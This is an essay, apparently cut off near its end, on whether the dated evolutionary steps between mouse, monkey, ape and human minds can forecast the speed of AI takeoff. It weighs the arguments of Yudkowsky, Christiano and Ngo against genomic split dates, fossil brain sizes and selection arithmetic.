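# What the evolutionary gaps between mouse, monkey and human minds say about the speed of AI progress

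## The argument, the animal waypoints and their dates

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to animals. They place an AI system at the level of an insect, a mouse or a chimpanzee and ask how long it will take to reach and pass the human level. The human lineage passed through similar stages, including small mammals, early monkeys and apes, and geneticists and palaeontologists have dated much of it. Our last common ancestor with mice lived about eighty million years ago, and our last common ancestor with chimpanzees only about six million years ago. Several writers have based forecasts on these uneven intervals, reasoning that a stage that took evolution little time might also take engineers little time.

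In his 2017 post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, is wary of an intuitive timetable in which AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, Joe, an average person, in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. The dates are only illustrations, set a decade apart because the gaps feel about equally wide. He contrasts this timetable with one based on the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. The first two dates are the same, but AI reaches Joe's level on January 1, 2040, and Einstein's on January 2. Yudkowsky argues that by any objective measure, such as the evolutionary work involved, the number of neurons or performance on various tasks, the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is immense and the gap between Joe and Einstein is trivial.

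Mouse, chimpanzee and Joe are *waypoints* in these timetables, levels of ability on the way to human-level AI that are mostly named after animals. Waypoints are hard to define. Mice can't play chess, as Alexander remarks in the Slate Star Codex post, so "chess at the mouse level" means little until someone decides which abilities count. One reasonable test is whether the AI system, if it controlled the animal's body, would get through life about as well as the animal does. A system could pass that test and still be far better than any human at arithmetic.

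The step from Joe to Einstein lies inside the *human range*, the span of performance on a task from the weakest human to the best. Alexander's post is largely about why computers have spent decades inside that range in games such as chess. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. A takeoff that people in this debate call slow may last only a few years. Yudkowsky's picture links the human range to takeoff speed, because an AI system that gets from Joe to Einstein in a day has no evident reason to slow down when it reaches Einstein's level.

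### From evolutionary time to AI time

Written out in full, the inference from animals to AI makes three claims:

1. The time evolution took to get from one waypoint to the next measures how hard that step was for evolution.
2. A step that was hard for evolution is hard for engineers too, in roughly the same proportion.
3. The time AI took over an early step therefore predicts the time it will take over a later one.

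Together they imply that the time AI takes for the later step equals the time it takes for the earlier step, multiplied by the later evolutionary interval and divided by the earlier one.

In Alexander's first decade, AI goes from the mouse level in 2020 to the chimpanzee level in 2030. The human line took about 75 million years to get from the ancestor it shares with mice to the ancestor it shares with chimpanzees, and has had about 6 million years since. At the same rate, AI should get from chimpanzee to Joe in 10 × 6 ÷ 75 years, or about ten months. That is more abrupt than the rival timetable in Alexander's post, which leaves a decade for that step. One day of AI progress would correspond to about 20,000 years of evolution, so a one-day step from Joe to Einstein treats them as 20,000 years of evolution apart. Fossils can't be used to test that figure, because Joe and Einstein belong to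 one population.

The evolutionary intervals also end at humans, because nothing on Earth has evolved past the human level. Anyone using them to forecast takeoff has to assume that the trend continues beyond its last data point.

Each of the three claims could be false even if the other two are true. Selection for intelligence may have been much stronger in some periods than in others. Abilities that were hard to evolve may be easy to engineer, or the reverse. AI's early pace may have depended on growth in computing power that later speeds up or stops.

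Even people who accept all three claims draw opposite forecasts from the same intervals. About 93% of the time since the split from mice had passed before the human and chimpanzee lines split. If difficulty is proportional to evolutionary time, an AI system that can't yet match a monkey has nearly all the work ahead of it, and human-level AI is a long way off. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose chronology goes back to the first cells, reasoned along these lines. Someone who believes that AI has already reached the ape level can conclude from the same 93% that human-level AI is close and will come suddenly. The forecasters disagree about where AI now stands, which is hard to settle because a system may prove theorems but struggle to open a door.

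A short interval is also ambiguous because it may mean either that the step was small or that evolution took a large step quickly. To compare the sizes of the steps, Alexander tries a rough scale, the encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size and sometimes predicts how clever the animal is. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the gap between chimpanzee and human is larger as a difference (5 units against 2). Alexander says he does not know which measure to use.

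Suppose AI climbs this scale and takes ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee. The step from chimpanzee to human then takes another 25 years if AI gains a fixed number of units each year, or about seven if it grows by a fixed percentage each year. The estimate from evolutionary intervals was ten months. The ten months and the 25 years can both be fair readings of the record only if evolution gained units about thirty times faster after the chimpanzee split than before it.

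Alexander takes seriously the possibility that evolution crossed a wide gap in a short time. An AI system that improves at a steady rate would take longer to cross a wide gap. But if evolution crossed it so quickly, intelligence must be easy to scale up once it reaches a certain level. He compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. He concedes that this did not match the AI progress he saw in 2017, when building a better chess engine or self-driving car still took a lot of work.

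### The dates of the splits

Geneticists date the split between two lines by comparing the DNA of their living descendants. Each line collects its own mutations after the split, so the differences increase with time. The number of differences isn't enough to give a date, because the same number could come from a long time at a slow mutation rate or a short time at a fast one. Geneticists therefore also use fossils, since a fossil that clearly belongs to one branch sets a minimum age for the split.

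The best recent estimate for the split between humans and mice comes from Foley, Mason and colleagues (2023), in *A genomic timescale for placental mammal evolution*. They compared the genomes of 241 mammals and dated the evolutionary tree separately on 316 stretches of DNA, using 37 fossils to calibrate the dates. They estimate that the group containing humans and mice began 80.7 million years ago, with a 95% interval from 75.0 to 88.3. One side of that group contains primates, tree shrews and colugos, and the other contains rodents and rabbits. *Unique Aspects of Human Placentation* also dates the split between the two sides to about 80 million years ago. *The soft explosive model of placental mammal evolution* takes a minority view and dates the group's first split to the mass extinction 66 million years ago or soon after.

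The macaque is the usual laboratory monkey, and its line and ours separated when the Old World monkeys parted from the apes. Dos Reis, Gunnell and colleagues (2018), in *Using Phylogenomic Data to Explore the Effects of Relaxed Clocks*, analysed 367 primate species and put this split between 35.1 and 30.4 million years ago. Such dates depend heavily on the fossils and the model chosen. Their average estimate was 32.6 million years with one set of fossils and one model of how mutation rates vary, and 28.8 million with a different set and a different model. Most of the earlier estimates they list fall between 23 and 33 million years. They calculate that more DNA would hardly improve the dates of the main forks in the primate tree, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the fossils. *Genome sequencing and application of Taiwanese macaque Macaca cyclopis* puts the split at about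 29 million years ago.

Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, estimate that humans and chimpanzees split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, and that the orangutan line branched off between 18.2 and 19.6 million years ago. *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* gives about 7 and 17 million years for the same two events. *Sahelanthropus*, known from a skull found in Chad that is about 7 million years old, is the oldest candidate for a hominin, meaning a species on the human side of the split. If it is one, the split must be older than the skull, and so older than the range Yoo, Rhie and colleagues give. Dos Reis and colleagues set the minimum age of the split at 7.5 million years in the fossil set that used *Sahelanthropus*, and at 5.7 million in the one that used a younger species, *Orrorin*.

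| Split from the human line | Million years ago | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 80.7 (75.0–88.3) | Foley and colleagues |
| Macaque | 30.4–35.1 | Dos Reis and colleagues |
| Orangutan | 18.2–19.6 | Yoo and colleagues |
| Chimpanzee | 5.5–6.3 | Yoo and colleagues |

The working dates for the human line's splits from mice, macaques and chimpanzees are 80.7, 30 and 6 million years ago. On these dates, 50.7 million years, or 63% of the total, passed between the mouse and macaque splits. Another 24 million years, or 30%, passed between the macaque and chimpanzee splits, and the last 6 million years make up 7%. If the younger date of 66 million years for the mouse split is right, the shares become 55%, 36% and 9%, a change that would be too small to affect forecasts.

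The choice of animal affects the intervals more than the choice of date does. The monkeys of Central and South America split from the human line much earlier than macaques did, about 40.2 million years ago according to *Modeling the effects of climate risk on primates globally*. If "monkey level" means one of these monkeys, such as a capuchin, the first interval is 50% of the total and the next is 42%. Orangutans are apes, as chimpanzees are. If the two have comparable abilities, and both inherited them from their common ancestor, then the ape level already existed about 19 million years ago, and the last interval grows from 7% of the total to 23%.

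### Why a split is not a waypoint

A split is the point at which one population became two, and we can't infer from it what the animals could do. Living mice and monkeys are not our ancestors, and their lineages have been evolving for as long as ours since each split. The common ancestor at each split may have been less capable than any of its descendants.

The figure needs care even as a date for the fork. *The germline mutational process in rhesus macaque* distinguishes the time when two DNA lineages began to differ from the later time when the two populations stopped interbreeding. The gap between these times comes from variation that already existed in the ancestral population, and it is longer where that population was large. Yoo and colleagues estimate that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had a large effective population size, about 198,000 (roughly, the number of breeding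 animals that would account for the genetic variety). The gap can matter when dating a split six million years ago but hardly matters for one eighty million years ago.

The more serious problem is ability, for which the only direct evidence is the inside of fossil skulls. An endocast is a cast of the inner surface of the braincase, formed naturally when sediment fills a skull and hardens, or made by researchers. *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* treats brain volumes from endocasts as reliable and the finer details of folding as open to dispute. The volume is still a slight overestimate of the brain, since fluid, membranes and blood vessels take up some of the space, as *From fossils to mind* explains. Well-preserved endocasts are also extremely rare, which *Comparative Sulcal Morphology of the Late Miocene Fossil Ape, Rudapithecus hungaricus* names as a main obstacle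 to studying how ape and monkey brains evolved.

*Cerebral complexity preceded enlarged brain size and reduced olfactory bulbs* (Gonzales, Benefit and colleagues, 2015) reports a scan of the skull of *Victoriapithecus*, an Old World monkey that lived in Kenya 15 million years ago. Its braincase held 35.6 cubic centimetres, while living Old World monkeys of a similar or slightly smaller body size average about 65. Relative to its body, its brain was about the size of a lemur's and only slightly larger than that of *Aegyptopithecus*, a primate that lived 32 million years ago, before monkeys and apes split. So 10 to 15 million years after the split that forecasters use to date the monkey level, this monkey's brain was still much smaller than those of comparable living monkeys.

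Brains grew later, and separately on each side of the split. On the monkey side, Gonzales and colleagues find clearly larger brains by 8 or 9 million years ago, but the full modern size only in the Holocene, the period since the last ice age. A forecaster who required the brain size of a living macaque would have to date the monkey waypoint after the ape waypoint. On the ape side, the growth came earlier. Estimates for *Proconsul*, an ape of 17 to 18 million years ago, fall within the range of living monkeys and apes, though they rest on incomplete skulls and on a method that had earlier given 54 cubic centimetres for the *Victoriapithecus* skull. Gonzales and colleagues consider *Sahelanthropus* the first conclusive case of an ape-sized brain.

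The *Victoriapithecus* brain was small, but it already had the folds seen in living Old World monkeys, including some in regions that macaques use for colour vision and hand-eye coordination. Gonzales and colleagues conclude that brain size and organisation evolved independently. If folds rather than size define the waypoint, the monkey line reached it well before its brains grew.

### The shares by brain size

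Hominin brains stayed about the size of an ape's for perhaps four million years after the split from chimpanzees, then grew rapidly, with nearly all of the growth in the last three million years. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives *Sahelanthropus* 360–370 millilitres, well below the average of 405 for living chimpanzees, and gives *Ardipithecus*, which lived about 4.4 million years ago, 300–350. *Australopithecus africanus* lived in southern Africa roughly three to two million years ago. *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers* gives its adult skulls a range of 391–568 millilitres, compared with 307–461 for chimpanzees and 372–623 for gorillas. Human brains today are three to four times the size of an ape's, and a sample of 46 men that Alexander cites ran from 1,050 to 1,500 millilitres.

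These fossils give a second way to date the waypoints, by brain size on the human line instead of by the splits. The mouse waypoint stays at 80.7 million years, assuming the common ancestor had a roughly mouse-sized brain. *Proconsul* had a monkey-sized brain about 17.5 million years ago. The ape waypoint could be either the first secure ape-sized brain, at 7 million years, or the end of the flat stretch, at about 3 million. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to Alexander's opening decade, the ten years in which AI gets from the mouse level to the ape level. The shares in the third row add up to 99 because of rounding.

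| Dating of the waypoints | Mouse to monkey | Monkey to ape | Ape to human | AI's time from ape to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits from mouse, macaque, chimpanzee (80.7, 30, 6) | 63% | 30% | 7% | 10 months |
| The same, with the mouse split at 66 | 55% | 36% | 9% | 12 months |
| American monkeys in place of macaques (40.2) | 50% | 42% | 7% | 10 months |
| Orangutan in place of chimpanzee (18.9) | 63% | 14% | 23% | 3 years |
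| Brain size, first ape-sized brain (17.5, 7) | 78% | 13% | 9% | 11 months |
| Brain size, start of rapid growth (17.5, 3) | 78% | 18% | 4% | 5 months |

Dating the waypoints by skulls instead of lineage splits changes the middle of the record most. The share of the total between monkey and ape falls from 30% to 13% or 18%, and that result depends on *Proconsul*. Without it, the fossils only place the monkey waypoint between *Aegyptopithecus*, 32 million years ago, and *Sahelanthropus*, 7 million years ago, and the share of the total before that waypoint could be anywhere from 60% to 91%. A forecast that depends on how long AI should take to go from monkey to ape therefore has very little evidence behind it.

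The result for the last stretch is more robust. Its length varies about eightfold across the rows, from five months to three years, mostly because of the choice between an orangutan and the recent growth of hominin brains. Every row is still far short of the decade in the instinctive timetable. The rule of three would give equal decades only if the ape waypoint lay halfway along the record, about 40 million years ago, but the oldest fossil ape that Gonzales and colleagues mention is about 25 million years old. Errors in the dates are too small to make the steps equal, so anyone defending equal steps has to reject one of the three claims that turn evolutionary time into AI time.

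## Whether a long interval means a hard problem for evolution

An easy evolutionary change can take a species a very long time if its survival doesn't depend on making it. The first of the three claims relies on the length of an interval as a measure of how hard the step was, but the dates of the splits don't show how strongly natural selection favoured intelligence during that interval.

### What sets the speed of evolution

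A trait evolves when individuals differ in it, when their offspring inherit part of the difference, and when the difference affects how many offspring they have. Animal breeders put this into a formula called the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is how far the parents' average exceeds the population's average. The heritability, h², is the fraction of that difference that the offspring inherit. R, the response, is the change in the population's average after one generation. If a flock of sheep averages 60 kilograms and a farmer breeds only from animals averaging 66, S is 6 kilograms. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation should average 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 kilograms more.

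In the wild, S is the average advantage of the animals that breed, weighted by number of offspring, and it is usually tiny. It measures the *selection pressure* on a trait, meaning how strongly differences in the trait affect reproduction.

Suppose a species has to gain ten standard deviations in a mental ability with a heritability of 0.5. (About two thirds of individuals lie within one standard deviation of the average, so this gain would put the average animal far above the best one alive at the start.) If parents average 0.002 standard deviations above the population, the species gains 0.001 per generation and needs 10,000 generations. If parents average only 0.0002 above it, the species needs 100,000. At 25 years per generation, that is 250,000 years in the first case and 2.5 million in the second. Someone who judged difficulty by elapsed time would call the second case ten times harder,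 even though the gain and the biology that produces it are the same in both.

The equation works best over a few generations. Over longer periods selection uses up the existing variation, and further evolution depends on new mutations. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the standard formulas. A mutation whose carriers have 1 + s times the average number of offspring has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. In the paper's example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals, or about 22,000 years at 25 years a generation, and 94% of such mutations die out. With an advantage of 0.3%, the spread takes 8,750 generations and more than 99% die out. Under weaker selection, then, fewer mutations spread,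 and those that do take longer. A larger population produces more mutations and only slightly lengthens the time each takes to spread.

All these formulas measure time in generations. At 25 years each, a reasonable round figure for apes and humans, the six million years since the chimpanzee split contain about 240,000 generations, consistent with Yudkowsky's "few hundred thousand". The 75 million years between the mouse split and the chimpanzee split are harder to convert, because a mouse can breed within a few months of birth and our ancestors' generations presumably lengthened as they evolved larger bodies. The table therefore uses three possible average generation lengths for that interval. Its last column again assumes that AI takes ten years to get from the mouse level to the ape level.

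| Average generation before the chimpanzee split | Generations in that interval | Multiple of the 240,000 since | AI's time from ape to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.5 million | 31 | 4 months |
| 5 years | 15 million | 63 | 2 months |
| 2 years | 37.5 million | 156 | 3 weeks |

The same calculation in years gave ten months, so counting generations makes the last step look even shorter. But the table also shows that the two intervals would represent equal amounts of selection, and the timetable with equal decades would hold again, if selection for intelligence was 31 to 156 times stronger per generation after the chimpanzee split than before it. Measured per year, the required factor is 12.5. The first claim therefore depends on whether selection for intelligence could have varied that much.

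### Why selection for intelligence is weak and uneven

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) lists reasons why natural selection is an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom were asking how much computing power engineers would need to repeat evolution on a computer, and how much of the process they could skip, but the reasons apply equally to the intervals between mouse, monkey and human minds.

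Intelligence has disadvantages, including higher energy use and slower growth to maturity, and these can outweigh the benefit of cleverer behaviour. According to a letter in Inference (2021), muscle needs less than 5% of the energy that the same amount of brain tissue does, so most animals have the smallest brain that still lets them find food, avoid predators and compete for mates.

Danger also weakens selection for learning, because an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from what it learns. Apes generally live longer than small mammals, so learning probably became more valuable along the human line. Weak selection for intelligence slows the spread of each useful innovation, which also delays later innovations that depend on it.

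Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of selection goes into traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and can't use similarities between mutations' effects to guess which are worth trying. It can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse, even when larger changes would lead to a much better one. An engineer could notice this and start again from a different design, or use intelligence tests that gradually get harder.

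They can't say how much computing an engineer would save by avoiding these inefficiencies, and allow for anything from five to 25 orders of magnitude. If estimates of the total waste are that uncertain, the waste could plausibly differ between evolutionary periods by one or two orders of magnitude, which is the size of the factor in the table.

### Yudkowsky's reading of the human line

Yudkowsky draws his best-known conclusion from the short final interval. An early version appears in *Surprised by Brains*, a 2008 blog post from his debate with the economist Robin Hanson (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky imagines a sceptic and a believer arguing, before humans exist, about what brains will achieve. The sceptic says that hominins and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and share 95% of their genome, so chimpanzees ought to be 95% as good at trading ideas.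 The believer answers that the returns on brain complexity may be discontinuous. A small improvement in abstraction might let a mind search much faster, learning might compound during childhood, or a modest mind might lack a single part that would make it far more powerful, just as a walking animal might lack a single part needed for flight. The believer admits that he doesn't know which is right.

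In a second post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky suggests that one improvement led to another. In his account, modelling other minds helped hominins model themselves, which supported language, which produced politics, which rewarded outwitting rivals. He says that natural selection worked at a constant pace during hominin evolution and found a series of improvements that lay close together.

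The 2013 paper is more careful about selection and makes a narrower claim, that hominin evolution shows no sign of diminishing returns. If intelligence got rapidly harder to improve, each new gain would have taken evolution far longer than the last. Yet Yudkowsky puts the stretch from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* at about 3.2 million years and the later one from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* at about 1.8 million. He concedes that anyone could get the ratio they wanted by choosing which named fossils to compare, so he relies instead on the general pattern of brain sizes, tools, campfires and throat anatomy, which looks to him like a straight line or one that curves upward.

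Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If brains became more efficient, evolution could shrink them and save energy with no loss of thinking ability, and it would do so if extra ability brought sharply diminishing returns. Instead, hominin brains grew. He compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper lighting can lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on it. He infers that better brains made additional brain tissue more valuable, though he says the record gives almost no guide to how much more.

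Another piece of evidence offered against diminishing returns is that only one species dominates by intelligence, whereas millions of species are poisonous and none has taken over the "poison niche". If returns had diminished, chimpanzees should have had time to catch up on the easy early gains while hominins were making the harder later ones. This argument assumes that chimpanzees were under similar pressure to gain the same abilities. If they weren't, they could have stayed behind whatever the returns were.

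Yudkowsky largely accepts the objection that selection intensified. Competition between humans is more likely to depend on brains than competition between scorpions, so selection "almost certainly" focused more on brains as hominins did more with them. But he doubts that a thousandfold increase in selection would show in the anatomy, because complex adaptations have to evolve in sequence. A gene that is useful only alongside another gene has no advantage until the other is common. At 875 generations each, about 270 genes could have spread one after another since the chimpanzee split, although many unrelated ones could have spread side by side. He thinks this explains why the human brain still looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain.

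He then argues that one cannot defend the claim of diminishing returns by appealing to stronger selection. A mutation that brings too small an advantage almost never spreads, so every mutation that did spread must have brought a reasonably large one. If selection spread a great many of these, humans must be vastly more intelligent than chimpanzees, and if the gap is small, evolution crossed it with little selection. He allows one exception, which is if individuals competed to mate with the cleverest partner available. A slight mental edge could then have brought a large reproductive advantage, and the gain in fitness would overstate the gain in ability.

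Yudkowsky writes that the design differences between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* could be significant compared with those between mouse and *Australopithecus*, despite the much shorter time involved. So he doesn't assume, as the first claim must, that time measures difficulty. His case for a fast takeoff rests on the weaker point that progress did not level off as evolution approached the human level. On this view, an AI that improves itself could keep becoming more capable, with each gain helping it make the next.

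### Christiano's objection

The most influential reply is *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that evolution was hardly selecting for the abilities that set humans apart, because a chimpanzee's success depends little on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. These abilities overlap with the ones chimpanzees need, which is how humans could evolve at all, but the overlap is small enough that some simple changes might make a chimpanzee much better at them.

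A trait under steady selection improves gradually, but one that selection ignores can stay low for tens of millions of years and then rise quickly once it starts to matter. On this argument, the selection differential for technological ability (S in the breeder's equation) was close to zero until an ancestor's way of life changed and made it positive. The long interval before that change would then be almost no evidence that the ability was hard to evolve, because selection was acting mostly on other traits.

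Christiano's view could be tested by comparing humans and chimpanzees at tasks that chimpanzees evolved to do. If he is right, humans should be better by a much less dramatic margin, similar to that of chimpanzees over gibbons or gibbons over lemurs. He believes this is the case. Chimpanzees cannot build rockets at all, but no primate before humans was under selection for anything like that.

On this account, AI developers differ from evolution because they want useful systems from the start and test for usefulness at every stage, so there is no point at which a neglected ability suddenly begins to matter. Usefulness should therefore improve fairly smoothly, and systems slightly worse than a transformative one should appear shortly before it and already have a large effect.

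He also puts a limit on how much we can learn from the human case. Suppose someone thinks there was a 25% chance that shifting selection would produce a sudden jump like ours even if the returns to intelligence are smooth. The jump can then be at most four times as likely if intelligence is inherently jumpy as if it is smooth, so someone who gave the jumpy theory a 25% probability beforehand should raise it to 57% at most, however large the jump was.

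In 2021, Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that selection for chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other people had produced brains that could also design nuclear plants. It did this by adding a modest number of genes to an ape. He argued that this shows small changes to a design can open up a very wide range of abilities, regardless of what evolution was selecting for, and that AI developers might come across such a change too. He complained that Christiano had shown only that AI might develop differently, without a model of how it would develop.

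The blog post *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* reaches a similar conclusion from the way evolution searches. Because evolution moves in small steps, a rapid change in ability would imply a steep slope or a cliff somewhere in the space of possible designs. Developers may be more likely than evolution to go over it, because they aim directly at intelligence and look for the direction of fastest improvement. A commenter defended Christiano, arguing that if evolution began selecting for intelligence only late in the history of life, its progress after that could have been continuous and only look abrupt on an evolutionary timescale.

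I don't think either side's inference is strong enough to support a forecast. Yudkowsky is right that the human case shows large gains can come from small genetic changes, but Christiano's account explains why those gains would appear suddenly. The choice between them depends on whether AI developers can neglect an ability as evolution did.

### Whether developers would overlook what evolution overlooked

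Richard Ngo takes up this question in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He says Christiano's argument holds only if simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and if people continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. He gives the first condition about a 50% chance and the second about 30%, and calls both numbers very rough.

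Ngo doubts the second because scientists sometimes miss things. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, their 1969 book on the limits of simple networks. He also suspects that nobody watching chimpanzees would have predicted the enormous benefits of cultural learning before seeing an example.

Christiano could reply that other technologies rarely improve in sudden jumps, even when a field has neglected a big idea for years. Ngo expects that reply and thinks AI may be different, because a training algorithm does most of the detailed design, while people make only high-level choices. If an insight works by making better use of computing power, discovering it late produces a bigger jump, since developers will apply it to much more computing power than was available earlier. People also understand little of what happens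 inside a neural network, so a missing idea is harder to notice. And developers may be unable to specify the abilities they want, in which case they may select for something other than usefulness. They may train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills generalise, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, a language model that was trained to predict text and turned out to be able to do other things.

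Ngo himself offers one argument for Christiano's side. People can work around an AI system's weaknesses, so a system can be valuable even if it is bad at much of a job. A wild animal has no such help and has to be competent at everything it needs to do to survive. So the economic usefulness of AI could rise smoothly even if the underlying abilities arrive in jumps.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Ngo had missed the point. Christiano's argument requires developers to keep judging AI systems by usefulness, not to be cleverer than evolution. Shah would expect continuous progress from such developers even if they searched as blindly as evolution. He compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra when a problem in relativity calls for it and, thanks to the physics, learns it quickly. A graph would show a sudden jump in the student's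 algebra but not in their physics, yet nobody would say the student had made a mistake by not learning algebra earlier.

Ngo replied that culture eventually improves fitness enormously, so describing evolution as pursuing fitness badly is roughly equivalent to describing it as not pursuing culture. Shah thought one could predict more from the second description. Their exchange raises a factual question about whether a monkey born slightly better at learning from others and passing skills on has more surviving young. Shah thinks it doesn't. If it does, and species have still failed to develop culture, the obstacle is presumably biological and the step was hard.

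Shah and Ngo also discussed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than the human line's was, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt. The experiment would separate the two explanations because the selection pressure stays constant, so any remaining jump must come from the biology.

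Another commenter multiplied Ngo's probabilities and found that they gave Christiano's argument only a 15% chance of being right. Ngo had still moved only a little towards expecting a fast takeoff. He explained that he was four steps into a chain of arguments and rebuttals, and that at each step he became less confident that the dispute was about the right thing. His doubt is a fair one, and it applies to Christiano's side of the debate as well.

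### The role of culture

Ngo chose culture as his test case because people build on what others have already learned. A human who had to work everything out alone would not get to the Moon. If human success comes mainly from learning from one another, the final interval is the time evolution took to produce good social learners, and the gap between humans and chimpanzees may be much smaller in individual intelligence than in achievements.

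Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, explains the mechanism by comparing humans with most other animals. In most animals, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes, slightly changed, pass to the next. Humans also pass on some of what they know. Once they began doing this, knowledge could grow over centuries without any further change in the brain.

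Ngo considers three possible explanations for why other animals lack the channel. He gives a 40% chance that advanced cultural skills, such as language and teaching, are of little use to a species that isn't already clever and sociable. He gives 45% to the view closest to Christiano's, that such skills would be useful but natural selection doesn't favour them directly. He gives 15% to the possibility that they are too complicated for a less capable species to evolve.

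Some arithmetic supports the first explanation. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the chain breaks on average at the tenth learner. At 95% it breaks at the twentieth, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long a skill survives. Work by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, which Ngo cites, supports the idea that culture becomes much more useful as copying improves. Gradual improvements in a species' memory and attention could therefore make its culture take off abruptly. But some skills are much easier to copy than others, and if a species masters them one at a time, the total number of skills it can keep may still rise smoothly.

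The second explanation relies on a difficulty in how selection works. Language is useless to the first speaker without a listener, and a speaker who gives away valuable information may get nothing back. Christiano likewise argues that intelligence hugely benefits a group of humans, but that selection acts mostly on individuals, who barely gain from teaching the next generation. Ngo answers that animals have overcome similar obstacles to altruism, often by starting among relatives, and that Laland suspects language also began among relatives.

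Culture weakens the argument for a fast takeoff if acquiring it was a one-time gain. A species can go from having no accumulated knowledge to having some only once, and an AI system that reached the human level would have no similar gain ahead of it. Today's language models already learn from a large part of what people have written, so they get much of that gain before they reach the human level. Developers can also copy a trained model and keep training it, so AI never had the problem that what an individual learns is lost when it dies.

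In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky is willing to believe that hominins crossed thresholds that brought a one-time gain, but he doubts that a species as young as ours is already 99% of the way over one. Humans communicate by slow, lossy speech, whereas AI systems might copy complete skills exactly or make thousands of copies of their best thinker. He also asks why the printing press, which only improved on writing, seems to have brought larger returns than writing did. He grants that the first 1% of sharing might be worth far more than the other 99%, and doesn't think growth records alone can settle the matter.

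### What brain-size evidence can settle

Brain size can be estimated from fossils, while culture and intelligence mostly can't, so it offers the best chance of checking parts of the dispute. The growth rate is fairly clear. Over the last three million years, or some 120,000 generations, brains grew from about 450 millilitres, the middle of the range for *Australopithecus africanus*, to about 1,350. That is an average of 0.0075 millilitres per generation.

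If the heritability was 0.5, the breeder's equation implies that this growth required parents' brains to be 0.015 millilitres larger than the population's average. That is about a third of a drop of water, while adult skulls of *Australopithecus africanus* differ by up to 177 millilitres. Actual selection was surely less steady, with bursts and reversals that cancel out in the average. But even the fastest brain growth in our lineage needed only very weak net selection, so a limit on how fast evolution can enlarge brains can't explain the long interval before it. Either a bigger brain's benefits didn't outweigh its drawbacks, or a bigger brain would have been no use without other changes.

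Brains also grew faster in the later period. A mouse's brain is about 0.4 millilitres and a chimpanzee's about 400, a difference of ten doublings. Spread over the 75 million years between the two splits, that is one doubling every 7.5 million years. During the last three million years, hominin brains doubled about every 1.9 million years. The growth rate rose fourfold per year, and about twentyfold per generation if earlier generations averaged five years. Much of the earlier growth accompanied larger bodies, so the speedup relative to body size was even greater.

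This supports Yudkowsky's claim that growth did not slow down on the way to humans. It doesn't show that intelligence got easier to improve, because stronger selection would produce the same acceleration. The long delay before hominin brains began to grow also fits Christiano's view, since we would expect it if a later change in how hominins lived made the benefits of larger brains outweigh their drawbacks. Yudkowsky's cascade would also predict a late start if evolution took a long time to find the first step.

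Brains also grew in other animals that never developed technology. Old World monkeys enlarged their brains independently of apes, and some whales and dolphins have unusually large brains too, as the letter in Inference mentions. Large brains have therefore been useful in several ways of life, and whatever humans gained beyond that must come from what their brains do or from how they share knowledge. We can't determine which from fossil skulls. Human brain growth also didn't continue to the present. Yudkowsky points out that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and concludes that recent selection for brain size alone has not been strong.

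Geneticists could eventually use genomes to measure how much selection on the brain took place in each interval, which the first claim depends on. Yudkowsky cites a 2007 claim that genetic change in humans has sped up a hundredfold since the start of agriculture, but he notes that much of it may concern milk, wheat and skin colour. To test whether selection on the brain rose by the 31 to 156 times needed to make the intervals equal, they would have to count the beneficial changes in genes that affect the brain, before and after the chimpanzee split. Even a complete count wouldn't settle Ngo and Shah's disagreement, because it would measure how strongly selection acted on the brain, not which abilities it favoured.

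## What the need for observers does to the timing evidence

All the dates in the evolutionary record come from a planet where evolution produced humans. If that took extraordinary luck, nearly every planet with life would have nobody to study its fossils, and anyone who did study fossils would live on one of the exceptions. This bias is called an *observation selection effect*, and it arises because observers can only see a history that produced them. The six million years since the chimpanzee split might therefore be short because the last step was easy, or because our planet was lucky.

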